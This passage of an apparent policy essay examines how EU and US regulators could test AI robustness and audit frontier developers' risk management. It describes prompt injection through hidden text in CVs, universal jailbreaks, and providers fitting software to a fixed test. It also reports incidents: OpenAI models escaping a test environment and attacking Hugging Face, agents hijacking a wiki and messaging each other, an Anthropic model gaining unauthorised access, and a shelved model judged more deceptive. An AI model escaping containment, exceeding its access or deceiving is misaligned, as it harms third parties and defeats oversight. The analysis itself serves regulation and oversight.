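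| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published, and harmonised since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026, with publication forecast for January 2027 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Comment period on an early draft closed in January 2026 |
| Robustness alone | EN 18229-5 | Project opened on 4 August 2026 |

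CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the quality management standard as the first to support the AI Act, and Digital Policy Alert records that it has taken effect. It covers how a provider organises its work, so a company could comply fully and still sell fragile software. The draft cybersecurity standard comes closer to a test because, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, it provides objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves a given aim. A separate project covers robustness, but its entry in the German standards body's catalogue, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists no draft.

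The standards are late partly because the experts began work before they knew the AI Act's final wording. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, over a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. The experts also took on a large programme, with 35 documents still in development in July 2026, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards. Under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive response from national members can skip the final vote, and the committee addresses the comments in the next version. This saves months, but a mistake already raised in the comments could remain in a text that gives companies a presumption of conformity.

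The European Union then postponed the high-risk rules, which were originally due to start applying in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, cites late standards and the late creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys.

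The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and argued that the EU had only given itself more time. This is largely right for robustness, since the postponement did not make "appropriate" any clearer. The same regulation also shows how hard it is to define such words in legislation. It bans AI systems that foreseeably produce fake intimate images unless they have "adequate" safeguards. Under a recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. An inspector now knows to ask for evidence that the safeguards work, but still has to decide what "sufficiently" means.

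### Who writes the standards and who can read them

The case for standards is that engineers can specify details a legislature cannot, such as how to prepare test data and how many times to run a test. The international draft listed in DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), for example, covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Experts can also revise a standard without a new law, and a small company gets a defined target instead of arguing with every authority about a vague word.

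One objection is that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part, as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) complained in slides for a standards seminar. National standards bodies cast the votes, and ETUC does not have an expert in each of the 34 member countries to influence them. It has a right to give an opinion, but said this right has "limited teeth". The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined a complaint about the AI committee's transparency and its mix of experts. In a 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman credited the Commission with clarifying its role but considered that important issues remained.

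Outsiders also have trouble seeing the texts. Work in progress is confidential, according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), and finished drafts cost money. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the draft standard on logging from €90.50. A job applicant might have to buy several such documents to learn how the law protects her. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to release four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, to two non-profit organisations. The EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society, has also recommended easier access in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*.

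These objections matter more for some parts of a standard than for others. How to count failures is mainly a technical question, but how many are acceptable depends on who suffers from them, and those people are rarely on the committee. The standard could therefore specify how to count failures, while a public authority sets the limit after a published consultation.

### Six decisions

Suppose that a company sells software that ranks job applications, and some applicants have begun to hide text in their CVs, in white letters on a white background, telling the software to put them first. A test for this has to settle six things:

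1. The system and its use. The test covers a specific version of the whole product, including the program that extracts text from documents, when employers use it to shortlist candidates for office jobs.
2. The attack and the attacker's resources. An applicant has one evening, an ordinary chatbot and no inside knowledge of the software.
3. The measure. The testers count how often a manipulated CV from an unsuitable applicant reaches the shortlist.
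4. The limit. At most 2 per cent of such attempts may succeed.
5. The sample. The testers make 1,000 attempts, write each one separately and calculate the uncertainty by a method named in advance.
6. The tester. An independent laboratory runs the test, although the AI Act allows providers of recruitment software to assess their own systems.

A second test would cover accidents, such as blurred scans and unusual layouts, because software that passes one test could fail the other. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches Article 15 with existing methods, including testing under extreme loads, checking for changes in the incoming data and deliberately causing faults in a realistic environment.

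The measure needs particular care because robustness tests often compare accuracy on clean data with accuracy on disturbed data. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable:

| | Clean CVs | Blurred scans |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants on the shortlist | 40 | 30 |
| Unsuitable applicants on the shortlist | 40 | 40 |
| Correct decisions overall | 95 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Suitable applicants found | 80 per cent | 60 per cent |

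A provider can report that blurred scans lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point, even though the software now misses 20 suitable applicants instead of 10. Nolte and colleagues warn of such "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks whichever measure makes its system look most stable. Writing the measure into the test before anyone sees the results removes that choice.

### Where the limit comes from

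In data security cases, authorities have judged whether measures were appropriate against published numbers, recognised guidance, an organisation's own targets and the practice of similar organisations. These benchmarks are less consistently useful for AI.

A published number worked for passwords because a formula gives the strength of any random password, but no formula predicts how software will respond to a CV that nobody has written yet. A 2 per cent limit on failures is meaningful only for a particular set of attacks, because a harder set could make the same software fail 10 per cent of the time. An authority therefore has to publish the test along with the number.

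Existing guidance mostly covers testing methods. For instance, the technical report *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (CEN-CENELEC, 2023) gives background on ways of assessing neural networks. Like the documents the ICO cited against British Airways, it can help show that a provider should have known how to test its system. It does not help much in judging a provider that ran the tests and got mediocre results.

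A provider's own target is more useful for AI robustness than for data security, where a company could choose not to set one. Article 13 makes the provider state the level of robustness it has tested, so an authority can check whether the product achieves it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist with a question about which numerical threshold corresponds to the appropriate level of robustness, but the provider answers it and may choose a figure that is easy to meet.

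Comparing similar products can show that a provider has declared too lenient a figure. An authority could run the same 1,000 CVs through five competing programs. If four of them let through between 1 and 3 per cent, a provider that declares 15 per cent would have to explain the difference. This is better evidence than the ICO had against Capita, when it compared the company with what other services promised. It also fits the AI Act, which requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. As before, the weakness is that every product on the market may be poor.

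For a system with a narrow use, the most workable test is therefore the declared level of robustness combined with a comparison, until an authority publishes a number. This test does not work for the safeguards on the most capable models if none of those safeguards can withstand a determined attacker.

### Twelve failures in a thousand

Suppose that the laboratory makes its 1,000 attempts and 12 succeed. The observed failure rate is 1.2 per cent, which is below the limit. But another 1,000 attempts might have produced 8 successes, or 17, and the limit concerns the software's true failure rate. Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval. One common method, the Wilson interval, uses this formula:

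ends of the interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed failure rate, n is the number of attempts and z depends on how confident the tester wants to be. For a two-sided 95 per cent interval, z is 1.96, which gives a range of about 0.7 to 2.1 per cent. The upper end is above the limit, so the software fails.

A tester who cares only whether the rate is too high can use a one-sided bound instead, for which z is 1.645. The upper bound is then about 1.9 per cent, and the software passes. Both calculations are standard and both are called "95 per cent", so a rule that requires only "95 per cent confidence" does not determine whether the software passes.

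The burden of proof matters even more:

| Rule | Most failures allowed in 1,000 attempts | Verdict on 12 failures |
|---|---|---|
| The observed rate is at most 2 per cent | 20 | Pass |
| The provider shows that the upper end of the two-sided interval is at most 2 per cent | 11 | Fail |
| The provider shows that the one-sided upper bound is at most 2 per cent | 12 | Pass |
| The authority must show that the one-sided lower bound is above 2 per cent | 27 | Pass |

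With 20 failures, the software would fail the test if the provider had to prove compliance, but pass if the authority had to prove a breach. A presumption of conformity can shift the burden of proof from the provider to the authority.

A larger sample leaves less room for argument. If the laboratory found 24 failures in 2,000 attempts, the rate would still be 1.2 per cent, but the software would pass under every rule in the table. A sample can also be too small for any software to pass, because even with no failures in 100 attempts, the one-sided upper bound is about 2.6 per cent. The attempts must also differ substantially. If the laboratory makes 1,000 CVs by changing the names in ten templates, it learns little more than it would from ten attempts.

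### Attackers who try again

A failure rate per attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can try many times. If each attempt has a 1.2 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.988⁵⁰, or about 45 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the success rate per attempt would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent. By the same Wilson formula, a laboratory would need about 2,700 attempts with no successes to show a rate that low.

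Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who sees the results will improve with practice, so the true chance may be higher than 45 per cent. If the software reacts the same way to every version of one applicant's CV, repeating the trick will not help and the chance may be lower. The test therefore has to state the attacker's resources. An applicant who can apply once for each job poses a different threat from someone with unlimited access to a chatbot.

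The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates the most capable models, has tested safeguards against attackers with skill and time. Safeguards here are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and a "universal jailbreak" is a technique that gets around them across a range of such requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. In February 2026 it reported that an automated attack had also produced them against the best-defended systems.

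The safeguards have still improved. The expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. For expert attackers, working time is a better measure than a failure rate because it shows how much the safeguard slows a person down. A supervisor could require, for example, that a team of three specialists fails to find a universal jailbreak within 200 hours. This could be checked, but the limit would need regular review because automation can make attacks faster. The 40-fold increase covers only two models and one kind of misuse, and AISI found that progress varied between models and types of request.

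### Keeping the test from becoming the target

If an authority tests every product with the same 1,000 manipulated CVs, providers will soon obtain them. A provider could then train its software to reject those CVs and pass without any failures, although an applicant who phrased the trick differently would still get through. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because engineers who fix each failure in the official test will gradually fit the product to the test. The authority can detect this by adding new manipulated CVs. If the software lets through 1 per cent of the old CVs and 8 per cent of the new ones, the old result overstated its robustness.

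The authority could keep the test secret, but providers would object, with some justification, that they cannot know what the law requires. The appeals court in the LabMD case refused to enforce an order for that reason. A compromise would be to run the test like a school exam, where pupils know the syllabus but not the questions. The authority could publish the kinds of attack, the attacker's resources, the measure, the limit and a practice set, and keep only the actual attack attempts secret.

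Skilled people then have to write new attempts for every round, and those people could also work for the companies they test. New attempts may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a provider could fail in 2029 with software that would have passed in 2028. Repeating some attempts in each round would show how much the difficulty had changed, but the repeated ones are the most likely to leak. A laboratory that tests a system on the provider's servers reveals its attempts to the provider. It can avoid this by running a copy of the system on its own computers, if the provider agrees or the law requires it.

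Secrecy is hardest to maintain on appeal. A company that fails will want to see the 12 CVs that got through, to argue that some of those applicants were suitable. If the court shows them to the company, the authority can no longer use them, and if it refuses, the company has to contest evidence it cannot see. The authority could disclose those 12 CVs and replace them for the next round. Replacing 12 takes little work, but a company that disputes the whole sample could force the authority to replace all 1,000.

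## Checking whether a frontier developer's risk management is adequate

A robustness test like the one for recruitment software measures one kind of failure in one product. Developers of the most capable AI models also have to manage dangers that nobody has fully listed. Their supervisor has to decide whether they looked for the right dangers, measured them properly and acted on the results.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

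Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely. The law presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test and secure the model, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", as quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), and report serious incidents without undue delay.

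The details are in the Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk and a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting. The experts assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

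Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, and those that refuse, as Meta did in 2025, can show compliance in another way. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that it gives them no presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards can provide. A signatory that follows the Code could still be in breach of the AI Act, just as an approved code did not protect SCHUFA.

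Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory defines tiers, which are levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. The table divides the Code's main requirements into what the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, could check today and what still takes judgement.

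| Requirement | Checkable now | Still a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Written framework | Whether it exists, when it last changed and whether the AI Office received it within five business days | Whether it is "state-of-the-art" |
| Risk acceptance criteria | Whether each of the four risks has measurable tiers, including one the model has not reached | Whether the tiers and the safety margin are "appropriate" |
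| Evaluations | Whether the company ran them and supplied at least five random samples from each relevant one | Whether they brought out everything the model can do |
| Model report | Whether the AI Office had it by the release date, or had an interim version and agreed to a short delay | Whether the reasons for accepting the risk are convincing |
| Named responsibilities | Who holds each of four roles | Whether those people have enough resources and influence |
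| Incident reports | Whether the company met deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Whether the event was a serious incident, and when the company knew |

The Code's glossary does little to clarify the right-hand column. "Appropriate" means "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. Best practice is defined as whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept as best. There are only a few such providers, so they largely set the benchmark the AI Office will use to judge them.

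### Who answers for the risk

The European Commission has begun to clarify one of these requirements. Its report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, focuses on Measure 8.1 of the Code. The measure requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that the system is adequate.

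The report interprets the measure as a court would, using its ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose. It then notes how the measure reflects good practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses both the legal interpretation and the industry practice to produce priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

Opinion 03/2013 did something similar for purpose limitation by breaking "incompatible" down into factors and examples. Neither document is binding, but the 2013 opinion interpreted a law that regulators had been applying for years. The new report interprets a voluntary code that has produced no decided cases, so it has to draw on experience from elsewhere.

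The Code already gives the inspector something to work with, because it presumes that a company complies with Measure 8.1 if it meets four conditions:

- A board committee or an independent body oversees the management of systemic risk.
- The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates.
- Another executive, who must not run research or products, supports and monitors them.
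- Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, gives the board assurance that the system is adequate.

An inspector can check most of this from an organisation chart, job descriptions and board minutes. These documents may show compliance on paper even if the people they describe have no real influence. The inspector could also ask when the monitoring executive last opposed a release and what happened next. An executive who has never objected may be powerless or work for a careful company, so the answer only helps the inspector decide where to look further.

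The same method would be harder to use for risk acceptance criteria than for separating the people who run a dangerous operation from the people who check it. Other industries have long experience with that separation, but legal interpretation cannot determine how good a model may be at hacking before its developer has to withhold it.

### Do criteria exist, and could any result fail them?

An inspector can examine a developer's file by asking five questions. The first is whether the developer wrote its acceptance criteria before it knew the results. The precedent is the data protection principle of purpose limitation, which requires a controller to decide why it needs personal data by the time it collects the data.

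The Code requires a company to confirm its framework at least two weeks before it releases a model, and to log every update with a date, a version number and a reason. It doesn't forbid changing a criterion after seeing the test results, so the inspector should compare the date of the last change to a criterion with the date of the first relevant test result. If the change came later, the company needs a good explanation.

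The next question is whether any result could fail the criteria. Acceptance criteria can be as empty as "development of a generative AI model", the purpose that the CNIL rejected. Compare two ways of writing one for cyberattacks:

- The company will not release a model if the remaining cyber risk is unacceptable.
- A model reaches the top tier if it takes over a named simulated company network, without human help, in at least 2 of 20 attempts. The company will not release such a model until three outside specialists have spent 200 hours trying to get past its safeguards and failed.

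Under the first version, the company decides what is unacceptable after seeing the results, so it can approve the release whatever they are. The second version specifies the test, the count and the consequence, so any reader can describe a result that would prevent the release.

The Code favours the second version by requiring measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. A company could still set its next tier so high that no model will reach it for years. The inspector can notice this because the company must also estimate when it expects a model to exceed the highest tier its models have already reached. If the estimate is ten years, the inspector can ask why there is no tier in between.

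### Does the evidence address the criteria?

Suppose a company judges biological weapons risk by whether its model can guide a beginner through laboratory work, but its evidence is the model's score on a multiple-choice biology exam. Even if the score is correct, it doesn't show whether the model can give that guidance. After the hack of the Bulgarian revenue agency, the CJEU told national courts to examine the content of security measures and their practical effect. The equivalent for frontier AI is to read the tests themselves, not only a summary of their results.

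Other gaps are less obvious. The company may have tested an earlier version of the model, tested it without the tools a real attacker would use, or made too few attempts. If the criterion is a success rate below 20 per cent and the model fails all ten attempts, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound under the Wilson formula is still about 21 per cent, so ten attempts are too few to show that the model meets the criterion. Twenty failures in a row would lower the bound to about 12 per cent.

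The inspector doesn't have to rely entirely on the company's figures. The model report includes random samples, and the AI Office can ask for more. With some exceptions for safer models, the company must give independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and it normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days. The Commission can also test a model itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on how companies must provide access and how the Commission selects independent experts.

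The UK's AI Security Institute reported an outside check of this kind in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026. Both OpenAI models, working unaided, compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The institute believes this supports OpenAI's own rating of the two models as "Critical" for cyber risk.

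The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do, but the testers had switched off the safeguards, so it doesn't show whether those on the released versions are good enough. An inspector would need separate evidence for that, such as tests that try to get past the safeguards.

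### Did the release decision follow the criteria?

Signatories may release a model only if they have found its risks acceptable under their own criteria. The model report must justify this finding, explain how the company made the decision and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company must also keep track of its key decisions and supply this information on request. The inspector can then compare the decision with the criteria and the results.

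The ICO set a precedent in security breach cases by using organisations' own targets as evidence. A developer that released a model above its own limit would be in a similar position to British Airways, which could not find the risk assessment behind an exception to its own login policy. The developer might have a good reason, but it would need to have recorded that reason before the release.

Decisions not to release a model are also useful evidence. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was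 permitted to do.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A model that never reaches the market needs no model report, so the AI Office would have to ask OpenAI for the shelved model's test results. If OpenAI ran the same tests on both models and kept the same limits, the criteria worked as intended. If it changed the tests or the limits between the two, the inspector should ask why.

### Were incidents reported on time?

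The Code's deadlines for an initial report depend on what the model helped to cause:

| Harm | Days after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 |

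The company then has to send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline works the same way. The Irish DPC enforced it against Bank of Ireland by comparing dates, which is simple once everyone agrees on what happened and when the company knew.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI said the following week that its models were (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI's technical report later showed that a team had seen models reaching the internet in late May and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation (The Next Web, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

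The five-day deadline would run from when OpenAI knew its model was involved in the July attack. The earlier escapes look more like what the Code calls "near misses", which have no reporting deadline of their own. A near miss can require a company to reassess its framework and update its model report, but only if it casts enough doubt on the company's earlier conclusions. The Code is therefore weakest when a report could have prevented the harm.

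In the spring, OpenAI agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki, where they left about 18,000 posts and passed messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered the takeover. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the Commission has received a report but will not disclose when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident promptly. The article adds that no deadline clearly applies when a model misbehaves without causing measurable harm.

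A more basic dispute is whether the AI Act covers such tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank cep, points out that the model was unreleased and the evaluation internal, so there was no clear duty to report.

The opposing argument is that Article 55 expressly includes risks that may stem from a model's "development". *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code supports this wider reading, since signatories promise to manage risks before release as well as after, but a voluntary promise cannot extend the law. On cep's reading, a company could run a dangerous model internally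 for as long as it liked without having to report what the model did.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models and require corrective measures, and the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Refusing to answer a request can itself lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which the Code's drafters had recommended a year earlier.

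The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

By October the Commission was looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. During tests, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

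The Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December it was still assessing the replies, and Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

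Most of these questions are about facts and dates, where an authority's case is strongest. The Commission has not yet had to argue that a developer's criteria were too lenient. If it did, it would have to explain what stricter criteria should have looked like, and the company could reply that nobody had told it to meet them. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, so the fault requirement that protects companies under the GDPR will matter here as well.

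### Developers who write their own criteria

A company can pass all five questions and still meet only a standard it chose for itself. In an open letter to the European Council, civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Uuk reports that they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

A company can also withdraw a standard. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. Critics cited the decision in a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. One can reasonably argue that one company's pause achieves little if the others carry on, and openly withdrawing a promise is better than quietly breaking it. But an inspector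 relying on the old commitment would have had nothing left to enforce. The Code requires a signatory to explain such a change and send the new framework to the AI Office, but does not require the office's approval.

OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own standards, which is evidence that self-written criteria can constrain a developer. The company states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Outsiders still don't know exactly which limits the model missed, or by how much.

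The AI Security Institute's result matches OpenAI's "Critical" rating, but this is limited evidence that developers rate their models accurately, because a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate how dangerous its product is. Reassuring ratings need checking most, because a model wrongly rated "moderate" could reach the public without the safeguards it needs. A supervisor with limited time should therefore test some models that their developers consider safe.

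Comparing companies would also help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades frameworks against a common list, including a risk officer, a central risk team, internal audit and a board committee. The AI Office sees signatories' frameworks without redactions, so it could compare their tiers in the same way. If four companies add safeguards once a model can take over a small office network, and a fifth waits until it can shut down a power grid, the fifth has to justify the difference.

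If these close competitors loosened their criteria together, the AI Office would need its own minimum standard, such as a list of model abilities that require particular safeguards regardless of a company's own framework.

### What an inspector could check under American law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The inspector can therefore treat a departure from the framework as a breach of the law, although the developer writes the criteria.

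SB 53 also requires these developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which the EU's rules may not cover because of their research exemption. However, SB 53 defines incidents more narrowly than the EU does. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face breach might not have qualified on that ground.

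New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows much of the California model from January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended law leaves out that ban, which would have given the state more power, but compliance would have been very hard to check.

Members of Congress had put forward three major federal proposals by early December 2026, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what an inspector would be able to see:

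| Law or proposal | What an inspector could check | What would remain a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | The published framework, any departure from it, and incident reports due within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Whether the framework is strict enough |
| RAISE Act, New York | Similar documents, and incident reports due within 72 hours | Whether the framework is strict enough |
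| FRONTIER Act | Results of government evaluations | When a model is dangerous enough to block, since there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Whether the developer had approval before release | What the regulator should require before it approves a model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Safety work inside the company, through resident government evaluators | How fast capabilities may grow |

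The MONITOR Act would bring back the approach of the Council of Europe's 1973 resolution, under which an organisation needed authorisation for a new use of data. Under this approach, an inspector only has to ask to see the authorisation. The official who grants it has to make the difficult judgement, and that official needs criteria too.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the best access to the evidence, because its evaluators could watch the tests instead of reading about them afterwards. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A victim such as Hugging Face might then be able to claim compensation without proving that the developer's risk management was inadequate.

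### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues (2024) propose that legislators begin with broad principles for safe development and that regulators closely oversee how developers apply them. The requirements would probably become more specific over time. The proposal assumes that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. For each practice, from model evaluations to protecting a model against theft, they ask how specific the requirement should be and who should specify it.

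Data protection followed roughly this path, and the main objection is that it took so long. The Council of Europe required personal data to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive" in 1981, and 44 years later the CJEU was still deciding whether a railway could require customers to give their title. AI developers release new models every few months. The EU has moved faster on AI. Within about a year of the AI Act, the Code turned "without undue delay" into deadlines in days, which was possible because the Act provided for a code and somebody had the job of writing it.

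Another objection is that vague principles favour developers, who for now know the most. Companies' early habits can also become the accepted meaning of the law, as American employers' grievance procedures did. Schuett and colleagues rely on close oversight to prevent this, so their proposal depends on a regulator with enough skilled staff to keep developers from deciding what the principles mean.

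The case against writing precise rules immediately is still strong, because AI tests go out of date quickly. A model first beat the AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network in April 2026, and by December two models had beaten its hardest network. A legal definition of the most dangerous models based on the small network in spring would have been useless by winter.

Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards helps decide which requirements to make precise first. In the earlier example, a precise rule made up for its extra drafting time after 200 cases. If ten developers each release four models a year and assess each one for the Code's four risks, they make 160 decisions a year, so a similar rule would do so after 15 months. A rule that sets a particular test or score may not last that long. A rule requiring companies to write their criteria before they see the results would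 last that long, because it doesn't depend on what the models can do.

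## What an AI regulator needs before these methods will work

Data protection authorities had fairly good conditions for working out what "necessary" and "compatible" mean. They saw thousands of similar cases, and people who noticed something wrong complained to them. Their mistakes rarely did lasting damage. Customer databases changed slowly enough that a ruling was still useful when it came, and courts eventually ruled. The AI Office has fewer of these advantages when it supervises the most capable models, although it has some that data protection authorities lack.

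### Enough similar cases

The CNIL (2026) reports that in 2025 it received 20,150 complaints and 6,167 breach notifications and carried out 323 inspections. It issued 83 sanctions, 67 of them under a simplified procedure for cases that earlier decisions have made straightforward. A regulator that has handled many similar cases, such as shops' use of cameras, can tell the next shop fairly precisely what to do.

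There will never be a hundred frontier developers, but each one makes many decisions that an official could compare. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of what GPT-6 Astra can do. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. It scores 70 per cent under OpenAI's method and 30 per cent if refusals count as failures. Both methods are defensible, but a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which one the developer used.

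Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life at which developers have to make such choices. Each developer would state what it chose and why. The AI Office could then see which companies regularly differ from the others and ask them to explain, without prescribing the answers. Companies might learn to write reasons that sound acceptable, as some do in impact assessments. Nobody has tried this for frontier AI. The closest precedent is the EDPB's draft template for impact assessments, which makes controllers answer the same questions in the same order.

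### People who notice and complain

Almost half of the 6,521 breaches reported to the Irish DPC in 2025 involved letters or emails sent to the wrong person (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Someone who opens a neighbour's bank statement knows at once that something has gone wrong. The ICO's *Performance overview* shows that data protection complaints rose from 42,315 in 2024/25 to 76,743 in 2025/26.

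People harmed by an AI system often cannot tell that it was the cause. A hospital locked out of its files by ransomware does not know whether the attacker used a model, let alone whose. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, criticised the EU for learning about the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

The AI Office has opened three channels to make up for this. Anyone can report a suspected breach. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain if the developer fails in its duties on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity. People who work with developers can report confidentially. These insiders are the most likely to know about a dangerous test that harmed nobody, but they may risk their careers by reporting it. The Commission has run a similar anonymous tool for reporting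 cartels since 2017.

### Keeping up with new models

The Article 29 Working Party published its opinion explaining purpose limitation in 2013. Regulators and courts took another eleven years to reach the CJEU's 2024 judgment, which applied a different principle to Meta's use of personal data for advertising. The delay was bearable because Facebook was still using personal data for advertising when the court ruled.

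OpenAI's flagship model in late July 2026 was Sol (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). GPT-6 Astra had followed by September. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release, then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A developer that released a new flagship every two months would release 66 in eleven years.

Legislators had the same difficulty. Wolff, Lehr and Yoo (2024), in *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking*, write that in early 2023 one of the two politicians leading the Parliament's work on the AI Act did not expect it to cover generative AI in any depth. By December, negotiators had agreed on special duties for the most powerful general-purpose models.

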